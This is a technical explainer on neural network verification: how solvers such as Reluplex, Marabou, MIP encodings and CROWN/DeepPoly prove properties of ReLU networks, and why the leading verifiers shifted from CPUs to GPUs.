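# GPU acceleration of neural network verification through bound propagation

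## Neural network verification and the two kinds of processor

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods concerned with proving statements about what a trained neural network computes. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries either to prove that the network meets the condition for every input in the set or to find an input that violates the condition. Testing alone cannot prove this because the set contains far too many inputs to run.

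Until about 2020, the leading verifiers relied on solvers that run on ordinary processors (CPUs). Some used linear programming (LP), which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, or its extension mixed-integer programming (MIP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Others were SMT solvers, which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. The leading verifiers now do most of their work as matrix operations on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most neural networks are trained. At VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, every team used only CPUs in 2020, but the eight highest-placed tools of 2026 all ran on a machine with a GPU (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

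Proofs about neural networks may have moved to GPUs because the mathematics improved, or because the methods happened to suit the chip. The second explanation is known as the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines. Telling the two explanations apart, and understanding what the move changed, requires some knowledge of the verification problem and of CPUs and GPUs.

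### The problem and two standard examples

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state the problem this way. Let N be a network that maps an input vector x to an output vector N(x), let φ be a condition on inputs and ψ a condition on outputs. The verifier has to prove

∀x: x ⊨ φ ⇒ N(x) ⊨ ψ

(every x that satisfies φ has an output that satisfies ψ), or else produce a counterexample. Most verifiers work on the negated form, which asks whether a counterexample exists:

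∃x: x ⊨ φ ∧ N(x) ⊨ ¬ψ

"SAT", for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the property is false, while "UNSAT" means that the property holds. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

Image robustness is the most commonly verified property. A classifier computes a score yᵢ for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the network correctly assigns an image x₀ to class t, and an adversary can change every pixel by at most ε. Then φ is the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and ψ is the condition that y_t > yᵢ for every other class i. Finding a positive lower bound on y_t − yᵢ over φ for each such i proves the property. This reduces a question about infinitely many images to bounding a few minima, and much of the field consists of ways to do that quickly and tightly.

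The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting it into the memory of certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an array of 45 small networks that can replace the table and needs less than 3 MB. Each network covers one of five previous advisories combined with one of nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total.

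One property that Katz and colleagues wrote for these networks covers an intruder straight ahead and approaching. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder's bearing is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, its heading angle is at least 3.10 radians (nearly opposite to the aircraft's own course), and the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Another property, for a single network, covers distances from 0 to 60,760 feet and every possible angle, and requires that the network never advise a strong turn. Earlier certification work had run the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault at an input that was not simulated.

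A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it settles every instance, given enough time. An incomplete verifier is fast, but it may return "unknown" however long it runs. Adversarial attacks, which search for a bad input, can show that a property is false, but failing to find such an input does not prove that the property is true. In practice, a complete verifier can also leave the user without an answer if it reaches its time limit.

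### Phases, relaxations and branching

Each hidden layer of these networks computes z = Wx + b, with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and then applies an activation function, usually the ReLU, max(0, z), to every entry of z. A ReLU passes its input through unchanged in its active phase and outputs zero in its inactive phase. Verification is hard because the phases are unknown. If the phase of every neuron were known, the network would reduce to a single linear function, and an LP solver could check the property exactly.

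For many neurons, the input set determines whether the neuron is active or inactive. Suppose a verifier has computed a lower and an upper bound on z that hold for every input in the set. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual rule: the neuron is active if the lower bound is above zero, inactive if the upper bound is at or below zero, and unstable otherwise. Larger input sets tend to leave more neurons unstable, which is one reason a property over all distances and angles is much harder to verify than one over a narrow corridor of airspace.

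A toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows what a verifier can do about unstable neurons. Its two hidden neurons receive x and −x, and its output is y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|. Both neurons are unstable. The verifier's task is to prove that y ≤ 1.5. If it treats each neuron separately, each contributes between 0 and 1, so it can only conclude that y ≤ 2. It therefore has to answer "unknown", even though the true maximum is 1.

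Treating the neurons separately is an example of a relaxation: a simpler problem that covers every behaviour of the network, and usually some behaviours that the network does not have. Any bound on the relaxation therefore also holds for the network, which keeps the method sound, and the extra behaviours are what make it incomplete. A tighter relaxation helps here. Over the interval from −1 to 1, the straight line (z + 1)/2 lies on or above max(0, z). Substituting it for both neurons gives

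y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

and the property is proved. The separate intervals had lost the fact that both neurons depend on the same x, whereas the linear bounds keep it, and the two x terms cancel. Bound propagation applies this idea to whole networks by passing linear lower and upper bounds through the layers.

The alternative is to keep the crude relaxation and split the problem by whether the first neuron is active, which also determines whether the second is active. If the first neuron is active, x lies between 0 and 1, so the second neuron receives a value between −1 and 0 and is inactive, and y ≤ 1. If the first neuron is inactive, the same argument holds with the roles exchanged.

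Repeated splitting of this kind is called branch and bound, and most modern verifiers are based on it. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* as a search tree with the original problem at the root. At each node, the verifier computes bounds. If the bounds rule out every counterexample, it closes the node and does not split it further. If it finds a concrete counterexample, the search ends. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one for each phase. The property holds once no open nodes remain. A node with no unstable neurons is a linear problem, so checking such nodes exactly makes the procedure complete even when the bounds are loose.

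A verifier can also split the input set, for instance by halving the range of distances. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, but badly for images, which have hundreds or thousands of pixels to split on. Splitting on neurons is harder in a deep network than in the toy example, where "the first neuron is active" translated directly into a smaller range for x. A deep network has no such direct translation, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that a naive neuron split may fail to tighten the propagated bounds at all.

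The total computation in branch and bound is the number of nodes multiplied by the computation needed to bound each one. With n unstable neurons, the tree can have 2ⁿ leaves, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ if all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable. In practice, searches close most branches early, and tighter bounds close them earlier. Tighter bounds also take more work to compute at each node, so a method with looser bounds can still finish sooner if it processes nodes fast enough. Much of the competition between CPU and GPU verifiers is over this trade-off.

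### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property made of linear constraints is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of logic, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to be true. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU can check a clause with the expression

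1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which equals 1 if at least one of the q's is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. Adding up these values and requiring the sum to equal the number of clauses turns the whole formula into a verification problem.

The result was right, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) had to repair gaps in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a counterexample and running it through the network, but they did not show that a counterexample of manageable length always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phases of the neurons, which leaves only a linear program to solve. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the phases, and the problem takes only polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. It is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

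NP-completeness does not prove that verification needs exponential time. Claims that it does need exponential time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables needs time exponential in n. For example, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* to conclude that brute-force enumeration of a network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible method. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with algorithms that take 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) steps. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that this exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. They also show that many of the old lower bounds still hold in slightly weaker form under a conjecture from 1990, which the new algorithms do not refute. The NP-completeness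 of verification does not depend on either conjecture, and it still rules out a polynomial-time method unless P = NP.

The refutation does not make verifiers faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this design offer no speedup on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

### What each processor does well

A CPU core runs one sequence of instructions, called a thread, as fast as it can. According to NVIDIA's GPU programming guide, a CPU runs a few tens of threads in parallel, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly but with a much greater total output. A GPU uses more of its transistors for arithmetic, whereas a CPU uses more for caches, which keep data nearby, and for the circuitry that controls the flow of instructions.

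CPUs are therefore good at long chains of steps that each depend on the one before, programs that branch often, and data scattered irregularly through memory. According to NYU CDS's *Introduction to GPUs*, a GPU needs many data elements that all go through the same program, with a lot of arithmetic per memory access. While some threads wait for data, others calculate, so the chip can do without large caches. Matrix multiplication fits this description almost perfectly. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² input numbers, and each entry of the result can be calculated independently.

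Two machines that Amazon rents out illustrate the contrast. The organisers of VNN-COMP offered them in 2021 as equal in cost. Brix and colleagues list the machines' processors and memory. The GPU figures come from NVIDIA's *tesla volta v100 datasheet* (2019) and vary slightly with the version of the card.

| | CPU machine (r5.12xlarge) | GPU machine (p3.2xlarge) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual CPUs | 48 | 8 |
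| Main memory | 384 GB | 61 GB |
| GPU | none | V100 with 5,120 cores |
| GPU memory | none | 16 GB, read at 900 GB per second |
| GPU arithmetic, single precision | none | 14 to 15.7 trillion operations per second |
| GPU arithmetic, double precision | none | 7 to 7.8 trillion operations per second |

Throughput is a better basis for comparison than core counts, because a GPU "core" is little more than an arithmetic unit, while a CPU core can run its own program. According to study notes by charleslow, GPUs had about ten times the peak throughput of multicore CPUs in 2016. At that ratio, a CPU of the period would perform roughly 1.5 trillion single-precision operations per second, compared with the V100's 15 trillion. Only dense, regular work comes near these peak figures. The GPU machine also has a sixth as many virtual CPUs and less than half the main memory, so a program that cannot keep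 the GPU busy will probably run slower there.

Neural network verification involves both sequential and parallel work. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, moves from one candidate solution to the next, and each move depends on the last. Bound propagation consists largely of matrix products, and the open subproblems of a branch-and-bound tree are independent, so a GPU can bound many of them at once.

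## Reluplex, Marabou and mixed-integer solvers: verification on CPUs

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with Simplex", extends the simplex method to ReLUs. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier verifiers.

### How Reluplex searches

The simplex method looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable between a lower and an upper bound. It stores the equations in a tableau, which expresses some variables (the basic ones) in terms of the others (the non-basic ones). Changing a non-basic variable therefore changes the basic variables that depend on it. To correct a basic variable that is out of bounds, the method pivots, which means it swaps that variable with a non-basic one and substitutes the new equation into all the others. If no non-basic variable can move within its own bounds in a direction that would reduce the violation, the problem has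 no solution.

The tableau can represent a network's weighted sums but not its ReLUs. Reluplex therefore gives each neuron two variables, z for its input and h for its output, and temporarily allows them to violate h = max(0, z). It repairs the linear constraints first and then the violated ReLUs, but repairing the ReLUs may break linear constraints again.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the toy network with output y = |x|. The tableau contains z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = h₁ + h₂, and Reluplex searches for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, so y is too low. Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and a pivot then raises h₁ to 0.5. The first neuron is now inconsistent, with z₁ = 0 and h₁ = 0.5, so Reluplex sets z₁ to 0.5. This breaks z₁ = x, and a second pivot sets x to 0.5. That breaks z₂ = −x, and a third pivot sets z₂ to −0.5. The second neuron is already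 consistent, since max(0, −0.5) = 0, and the search ends with the solution x = 0.5.

Reluplex found this solution without deciding in advance which neurons were active. Repairs can repeat in a cycle, so Reluplex counts them and splits a neuron into its two phases after repairing it five times. The active case sets the lower bound of z to 0, and the inactive case sets the upper bound to 0. New bounds on one variable often imply tighter bounds on others. Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting about 10% of the neurons fixed the phases of the rest. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it traces the split that caused it and can undo several splits at once.

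A large network can require millions of pivots. SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, which is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues therefore used double-precision floating point. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

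### Run times on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries about two ACAS Xu networks, all of which had solutions. With a limit of four hours per query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial LP and MIP solver, solved three in about a second each but timed out on the other five, apparently whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds for each.

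The safety properties took much longer. The table gives five of the ten, with total times over all the networks tested.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
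| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – | – |

The head-on property took about 11 minutes per network, but the verifier failed on the last property in the table, which has a much larger input set. Larger input sets also made local robustness tests on a single network harder. Proving robustness around one test point took 6 seconds for perturbations of up to 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1.

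Although each network has 300 neurons, Reluplex never nested its splits more than about 70 deep, so it pruned most of the tree. It was slow because each split took a lot of computation. On the first property in the table, it made only about four splits per second.

### What Marabou changed

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. Its developers have since replaced much of the original design, as *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes. The current version expresses every case split as a change to variable bounds, so splitting adds no equations and does not require recomputing the tableau. This more than halved the simplex engine's running time.

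Marabou also now defaults to DeepSoI, a procedure from *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), instead of repairing ReLUs one at a time. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and searches for a point where the total is zero. For a neuron that satisfies h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, the violation is the smaller of h and h − z, which is zero exactly when h = max(0, z). An LP solver handles the linear constraints, while DeepSoI randomly changes the ReLU phases it targets. It then splits the neurons with the largest effect on the total.

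Marabou also runs bound propagation at each new search state before the solver continues. It can produce a proof certificate for a separate checker to examine, but not in parallel mode. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) still lists Marabou as a CPU tool, and it was the highest-scoring CPU tool of 2023.

Work on this family of verifiers continues. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds constraints that each involve several neurons, but only for a few selected neurons. With these constraints, Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on small image classifiers, in 17% less time. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks.

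### Encoding a ReLU with a whole-number variable

MIP solvers offer another way to handle the phases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode each unstable neuron with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on z, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

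With a = 0, the third constraint forces h to be 0, and the fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which has no effect because z is never below l. With a = 1, the fourth constraint gives h ≤ z, so h = z, and the third becomes h ≤ u, which has no effect. This is a "big-M" encoding, which uses constants large enough to disable whichever constraint does not apply. Earlier verifiers often replaced both −l and u with a single constant M, the larger of the two.

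Tight constants make verification much faster. Tjeng and colleagues first computed bounds quickly with interval arithmetic, then solved LPs for better ones only where these could still settle a neuron's phase or tighten its constraints. On one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image. Replacing l and u with −M and M raised the average to 4,598 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing bounds.

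Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on eight CPUs with 8 GB of memory. They report that it found the smallest successful perturbations 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although they took the Reluplex times from another paper. On a network with 107,496 units, it reached the time limit for only 0.31% of images.

Much of that gain in scale came from networks that were easier to verify because most of their neurons were stable. One network with 48,064 ReLUs had only 312 unstable ones per image on average, and verification took 46 seconds. A network with a tenth as many ReLUs had 546 unstable ones and took 136 seconds. The larger network was trained to minimise a bound on its worst-case error, while the smaller one was trained on adversarial examples.

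### The triangle relaxation

A MIP solver runs branch and bound of its own. It lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, solves the resulting LP, and then fixes individual a's to 0 or 1. For a given z, the two upper limits on h are equal at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which is where they allow the largest h. Substituting this value leaves

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU between l and u. Ruediger Ehlers introduced this triangle relaxation and the verifier Planet in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). Reluplex used the looser limit h ≤ u instead of the sloping upper line, which gives a region with three times the triangle's area when l = −2 and u = 2.

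An example with two inputs shows how a verifier combines this relaxation with splitting. The task is to prove that

f(x₁, x₂) = 2.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

is positive when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.5. Both neurons receive values between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic allows each to output 2 and gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The triangle relaxation limits each output to z/2 + 1. The two limits add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, so the LP gives −0.5. This is better, but still not a proof.

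The verifier now splits on the first neuron. In the inactive half, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and the neuron outputs 0. The second neuron can output at most 2, so f is at least 0.5. In the active half, the first neuron outputs exactly x₁ + x₂, but the second is still relaxed. The LP finds its minimum at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the triangle relaxation allows the second neuron to output 1 although its true output is 0. The bound is therefore still −0.5, and the verifier must also split on the second neuron.

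| Subproblem | LP lower bound on f | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | −0.5 | split on neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 0.5 | close |
| Neuron 1 active | −0.5 | split on neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 0.5 | close |
| Both neurons active | 0.5 | close |

Proving the property takes five LPs and three leaves. Reluplex's looser limit would give −1.5 instead of −0.5 at the two open nodes, but the tree would be the same. A tighter relaxation saves work only if it closes a node that would otherwise need splitting.

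### Branch and bound with linear programs

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound. Three choices define any such method: which subproblem to take next, how to split it and how to bound it. Reluplex and Planet both split on the phase of a neuron but bound their subproblems with different relaxations. This shared framework let Bunel and colleagues change one component at a time. Their best variant split the inputs, used a fast approximate bound to choose which input to split, and recomputed the triangle relaxation from scratch at every node.

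On 188 ACAS Xu properties, with one CPU core per run, Reluplex settled 79.26% within two hours. The new variant settled 98.40% within one hour and matched Reluplex's rate in about a hundredth of the time. Part of this advantage may be due to the LP solver, since the new variant used Gurobi and Reluplex used GLPK, which is free and possibly slower. At this stage, slower but tighter bounds gave better results, because the new variant needed far fewer nodes, even though it took 1.81 seconds per node, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet.

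Bounds computed with LPs lost their advantage on larger networks. The triangle relaxation needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron, which means solving two LPs per neuron at every node. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that a variant that did this could not solve even the easy properties of a convolutional network within 100 seconds. They did better with bounds that were faster to compute for the hidden neurons and a single LP per subproblem for the output. To choose which neuron to split, they scored all the unstable neurons in one backward pass through the network.

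Solving even one LP took 0.17 seconds on a network with 1,226 ReLUs and more than 2 seconds on one with 4,804. In an hour, a verifier could solve about 21,000 LPs on the smaller network and fewer than 1,800 on the larger one. Bunel and colleagues called the LPs the main bottleneck and suggested using GPUs to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. *Fast and Complete* (2020), which replaced the LPs with a GPU method, describes them as the typical way to compute bounds in branch and bound.

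### Spreading the search over CPU cores

CPU verifiers can solve different subproblems of a search tree on different cores. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes Split-and-Conquer, the algorithm Marabou uses to do this. It divides the problem into one part per core and gives each part a time limit. If a part times out, the algorithm divides it into four and gives each new part 1.5 times the previous limit. The work on a part that times out is lost, but when the property holds and there are at least four cores, fewer than a quarter of the solver calls can time out.

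The choice of split matters more on several cores than on one. Parts that take 10 and 300 seconds involve the same total work as parts that take 150 and 160, but two cores finish the second pair in almost half the time. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer to split on neurons whose bounds are nearly symmetric around zero. They measure this by (l + u)/(u − l), which is 0 for a symmetric neuron.

On 680 test problems with a limit of one hour each, Marabou solved 467 using one core. With eight cores, it solved only 416 when it split the inputs, which works badly for images. Splitting on neurons instead raised the number to 554, and further refinements raised it to 574. On five hard ACAS Xu problems, a cloud version kept getting faster as workers were added, up to more than a hundred, when the runs took only a few minutes.

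The same experiments included Neurify, a verifier that relies heavily on bound propagation and also ran on eight cores. It solved fewer problems overall (533), but was much faster on ACAS Xu, where it proved 133 properties in an average of 11 seconds each, while the refined Marabou proved 131 in an average of 410 seconds. Bound propagation therefore already had an advantage on networks with few inputs, even without a GPU. On the digit classifiers, Marabou proved more properties than Neurify (185 versus 153).

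### Why the simplex method gains little from a GPU

A hundred cloud workers can share a search tree, but the work within each subproblem is hard to spread across a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units. Pivots have to run one after another, as in the toy run above. Only the arithmetic inside a single pivot can be parallelised, and for networks of this size there is little of it.

The matrices are also sparse, meaning most of their entries are zero. Written as equations, the weighted sums of an ACAS Xu network form a matrix with 305 rows and 610 columns. Only about 7% of its entries are non-zero, because each neuron depends only on the layer before it. The matrices for convolutional networks are even sparser. CPU solvers save time by skipping the zeros, but this leads to irregular memory access, which GPUs handle badly. Most of the non-zero entries are layer weights, which form dense blocks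 in a fully connected network. A method that works through the network layer by layer can use these blocks as dense matrices, whereas a general LP solver treats the whole network as one sparse system.

Solvers can also save time by starting a subproblem from its parent's solution. A split changes only one or two bounds, so the solver often needs few further pivots. Bunel and colleagues kept a single Gurobi model for this kind of search and updated its constraints for each subproblem. A GPU could run many subproblems side by side, but each would need its own solver state and sequence of pivots, so the threads would no longer follow the same instructions.

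This is an argument from the structure of the algorithm, not a measurement, and it applies to the simplex method rather than to linear programming in general. Newer LP solvers use first-order methods, which do not pivot. To minimise c·v subject to Av = b and bounds on each entry of v, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method keeps a multiplier λ for every equation and repeats two steps:

v_new = clip(v − τ(c − Aᵀλ))
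λ_new = λ + σ(b − A(2v_new − v))

Here τ and σ are step sizes, and "clip" moves each entry back within its bounds. Almost all the computation is multiplication by A and its transpose, which a GPU can do in parallel. In *cuPDLP.jl* (2023), Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang reported that a GPU solver of this type performed comparably to Gurobi on standard LP benchmarks.

That result came two years after GPU verifiers had begun to win VNN-COMP, so it was not an option for the developers of Reluplex or Marabou. It does mean that linear programming was less tied to CPUs than it appeared in 2020. The LPs for small networks have only hundreds or thousands of variables, so a GPU would probably have to solve many of them at once to be worthwhile. First-order methods are slow to reach high precision, but a verifier may not need it. For any λ at all, the quantity

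b·λ + min (c − Aᵀλ)·v, with the minimum taken over the bounds on v alone

is a valid lower bound on the LP, apart from rounding errors. A verifier can therefore stop the iterations as soon as this bound is above zero.

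## CROWN, DeepPoly and GPUPoly: bounds computed by matrix multiplication

A lower bound does not have to be the exact optimum of a linear program to be valid, so incomplete verifiers compute one in a fixed number of steps, without a solver.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which passes one lower and one upper bound per neuron through the network. Suppose the inputs h to a layer z = Wh + b lie in a box with midpoint c and half-widths r. Then z lies between

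Wc + b − |W|r and Wc + b + |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the bounds l and u on its input into max(0, l) and max(0, u) on its output, and the next layer starts from there. Each layer takes two products of a matrix and a vector, so the whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Interval bounds are exact for a single ReLU, but they ignore how the values of different neurons are related, as the toy network showed, and the resulting errors accumulate in deeper networks. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tested interval bounds on a normally trained transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences. The network classified 82.0% of the test sentences correctly, but interval bounds could prove only 0.6% both correct and robust to replacing one word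 with a synonym. Linear bounds raised this to 65.0%.

### Two lines for each unstable neuron

Two groups developed essentially the same linear bounds at about the same time. CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*) comes from machine learning research. DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*) comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that tracks sets of possible values instead of following single runs. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used verifiers based on abstract interpretation.

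Both methods enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the sloping side of the triangle relaxation. The triangle also has two lower sides, 0 and z, but CROWN and DeepPoly keep only one lower line. Singh and colleagues explain that keeping both would make the number of constraints grow exponentially, because a sum of p neurons with positive weights would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds, one for each combination of sides.

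Both methods choose the lower line that minimises the area between the two lines. This area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1, so they use α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 if it is smaller. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always made the lower line parallel to the upper one. On networks with up to seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues found that the largest perturbation they could prove harmless was 19% to 26% larger when they chose the slope for each neuron. For a stable neuron, both lines coincide with the ReLU, so the relaxation loses no precision.

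CROWN also works for activation functions that are not piecewise linear, such as the sigmoid, because it only needs one line above the function and one below it. These lines are tangents or chords of the curve.

### The backward pass

The lines bound one neuron at a time. To bound the output f, CROWN starts at the last hidden layer, where f is a weighted sum of the neuron outputs:

f = a·h + d

To compute a lower bound on f, CROWN replaces each output hᵢ with one of its two lines, chosen by the sign of the coefficient aᵢ. If aᵢ is positive, a smaller hᵢ makes f smaller, so CROWN uses the lower line. If aᵢ is negative, a larger hᵢ makes f smaller, so it uses the upper line. For an upper bound on f, CROWN makes the opposite choices.

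Let sᵢ and tᵢ be the slope and intercept of the chosen line. The intercept is 0 for a lower line and −ul/(u − l) for the upper line of an unstable neuron. After the replacement, the bound is a weighted sum of the neuron inputs zᵢ. These are themselves weighted sums of the outputs of the layer before, z = Wh + b, and substituting this gives a new bound of the same form, with

a_new = (a ⊙ s)W
d_new = d + a·t + (a ⊙ s)·b

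where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. CROWN repeats this step until it reaches the input and has f ≥ a·x + d. If each input can move by at most ε from x₀, the minimum of the right-hand side is

a·x₀ − ε·Σ|aⱼ| + d

because each input simply moves to whichever end of its range lowers the sum. Similar formulas exist for perturbations measured in other norms.

In the two-input example,

f = 2.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

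both coefficients are −1, so the sign rule selects the upper line, (z + 2)/2, for each neuron:

f ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 0.5 − x₁

The x₂ terms cancel, as they did in the linear program. Since x₁ is at most 1, the minimum is −0.5, the same value the LP solver found. Computing it took one vector–matrix product and a few additions.

The two values agree because this network has one hidden layer and the bound uses only upper lines, which are the same in both methods. In general, given the same bounds on the hidden neurons, the backward pass can be as tight as the triangle LP but not tighter. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes the backward pass as a greedy, approximate way to solve such linear programs.

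Singh and colleagues extend the example with the same two neurons to show why a verifier should bound the property itself rather than each output. They add a second hidden layer with outputs h₃ and h₄, and two network outputs, y₁ = h₃ + h₄ + 1 and y₂ = h₄. The task is to prove that y₁ is always larger than y₂. Bounded separately, y₁ lies between 1 and 5.5 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so these bounds only guarantee that y₁ − y₂ is at least −1. If the backward pass starts from y₁ − y₂ instead, h₄ cancels before any relaxation, and the lower bound is 1.

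### Counting the operations

The lines for each neuron depend on l and u, so CROWN needs bounds on all the hidden neurons before it can bound the output. It gets them by running the same backward pass from every hidden layer in turn, starting with the first. The coefficient vectors of all the neurons in a layer form the rows of a matrix A, and one step back through the network becomes

A_new = (A₊D_low + A₋D_up)W

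Here A₊ contains the positive entries of A and A₋ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. D_low and D_up are diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of the lower and upper lines. The program therefore applies the sign rule without case analysis, by clipping A at zero in both directions, scaling the columns and multiplying by W.

In a network with m layers of n neurons each, every step multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ operations. A pass from layer k needs about k such steps, so the total over all layers grows as m²n³. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 500 neurons needs 15 matrix products for the lower bounds and 15 for the upper bounds, or about 9 billion operations in total.

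These products have to run in order because each layer's lines depend on the bounds from earlier layers. But 15 steps are few compared with the millions of pivots a simplex run can require. Each step contains hundreds of millions of operations, most of which can run at the same time. The rows of A do not depend on each other, so a program can process all the neurons of a layer together. It can also stack several images, or the margins over all the rival classes, into one larger batch. In a convolutional layer, the product with W becomes a transposed convolution, which neural network libraries already use to pass gradients backwards.

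Zhang and colleagues implemented CROWN for CPUs in NumPy, the standard Python library for array calculations. They noted that the underlying matrix library could spread most of the work over several threads, but they restricted it to one to make the comparison with other methods fair. On a four-layer digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN took 3.57 seconds on average to find the largest perturbation it could prove harmless to an image. On a six-layer network with 2,048 neurons per layer, it took 49 seconds. Reluplex was feasible only on much smaller networks, where it was orders of magnitude slower than CROWN.

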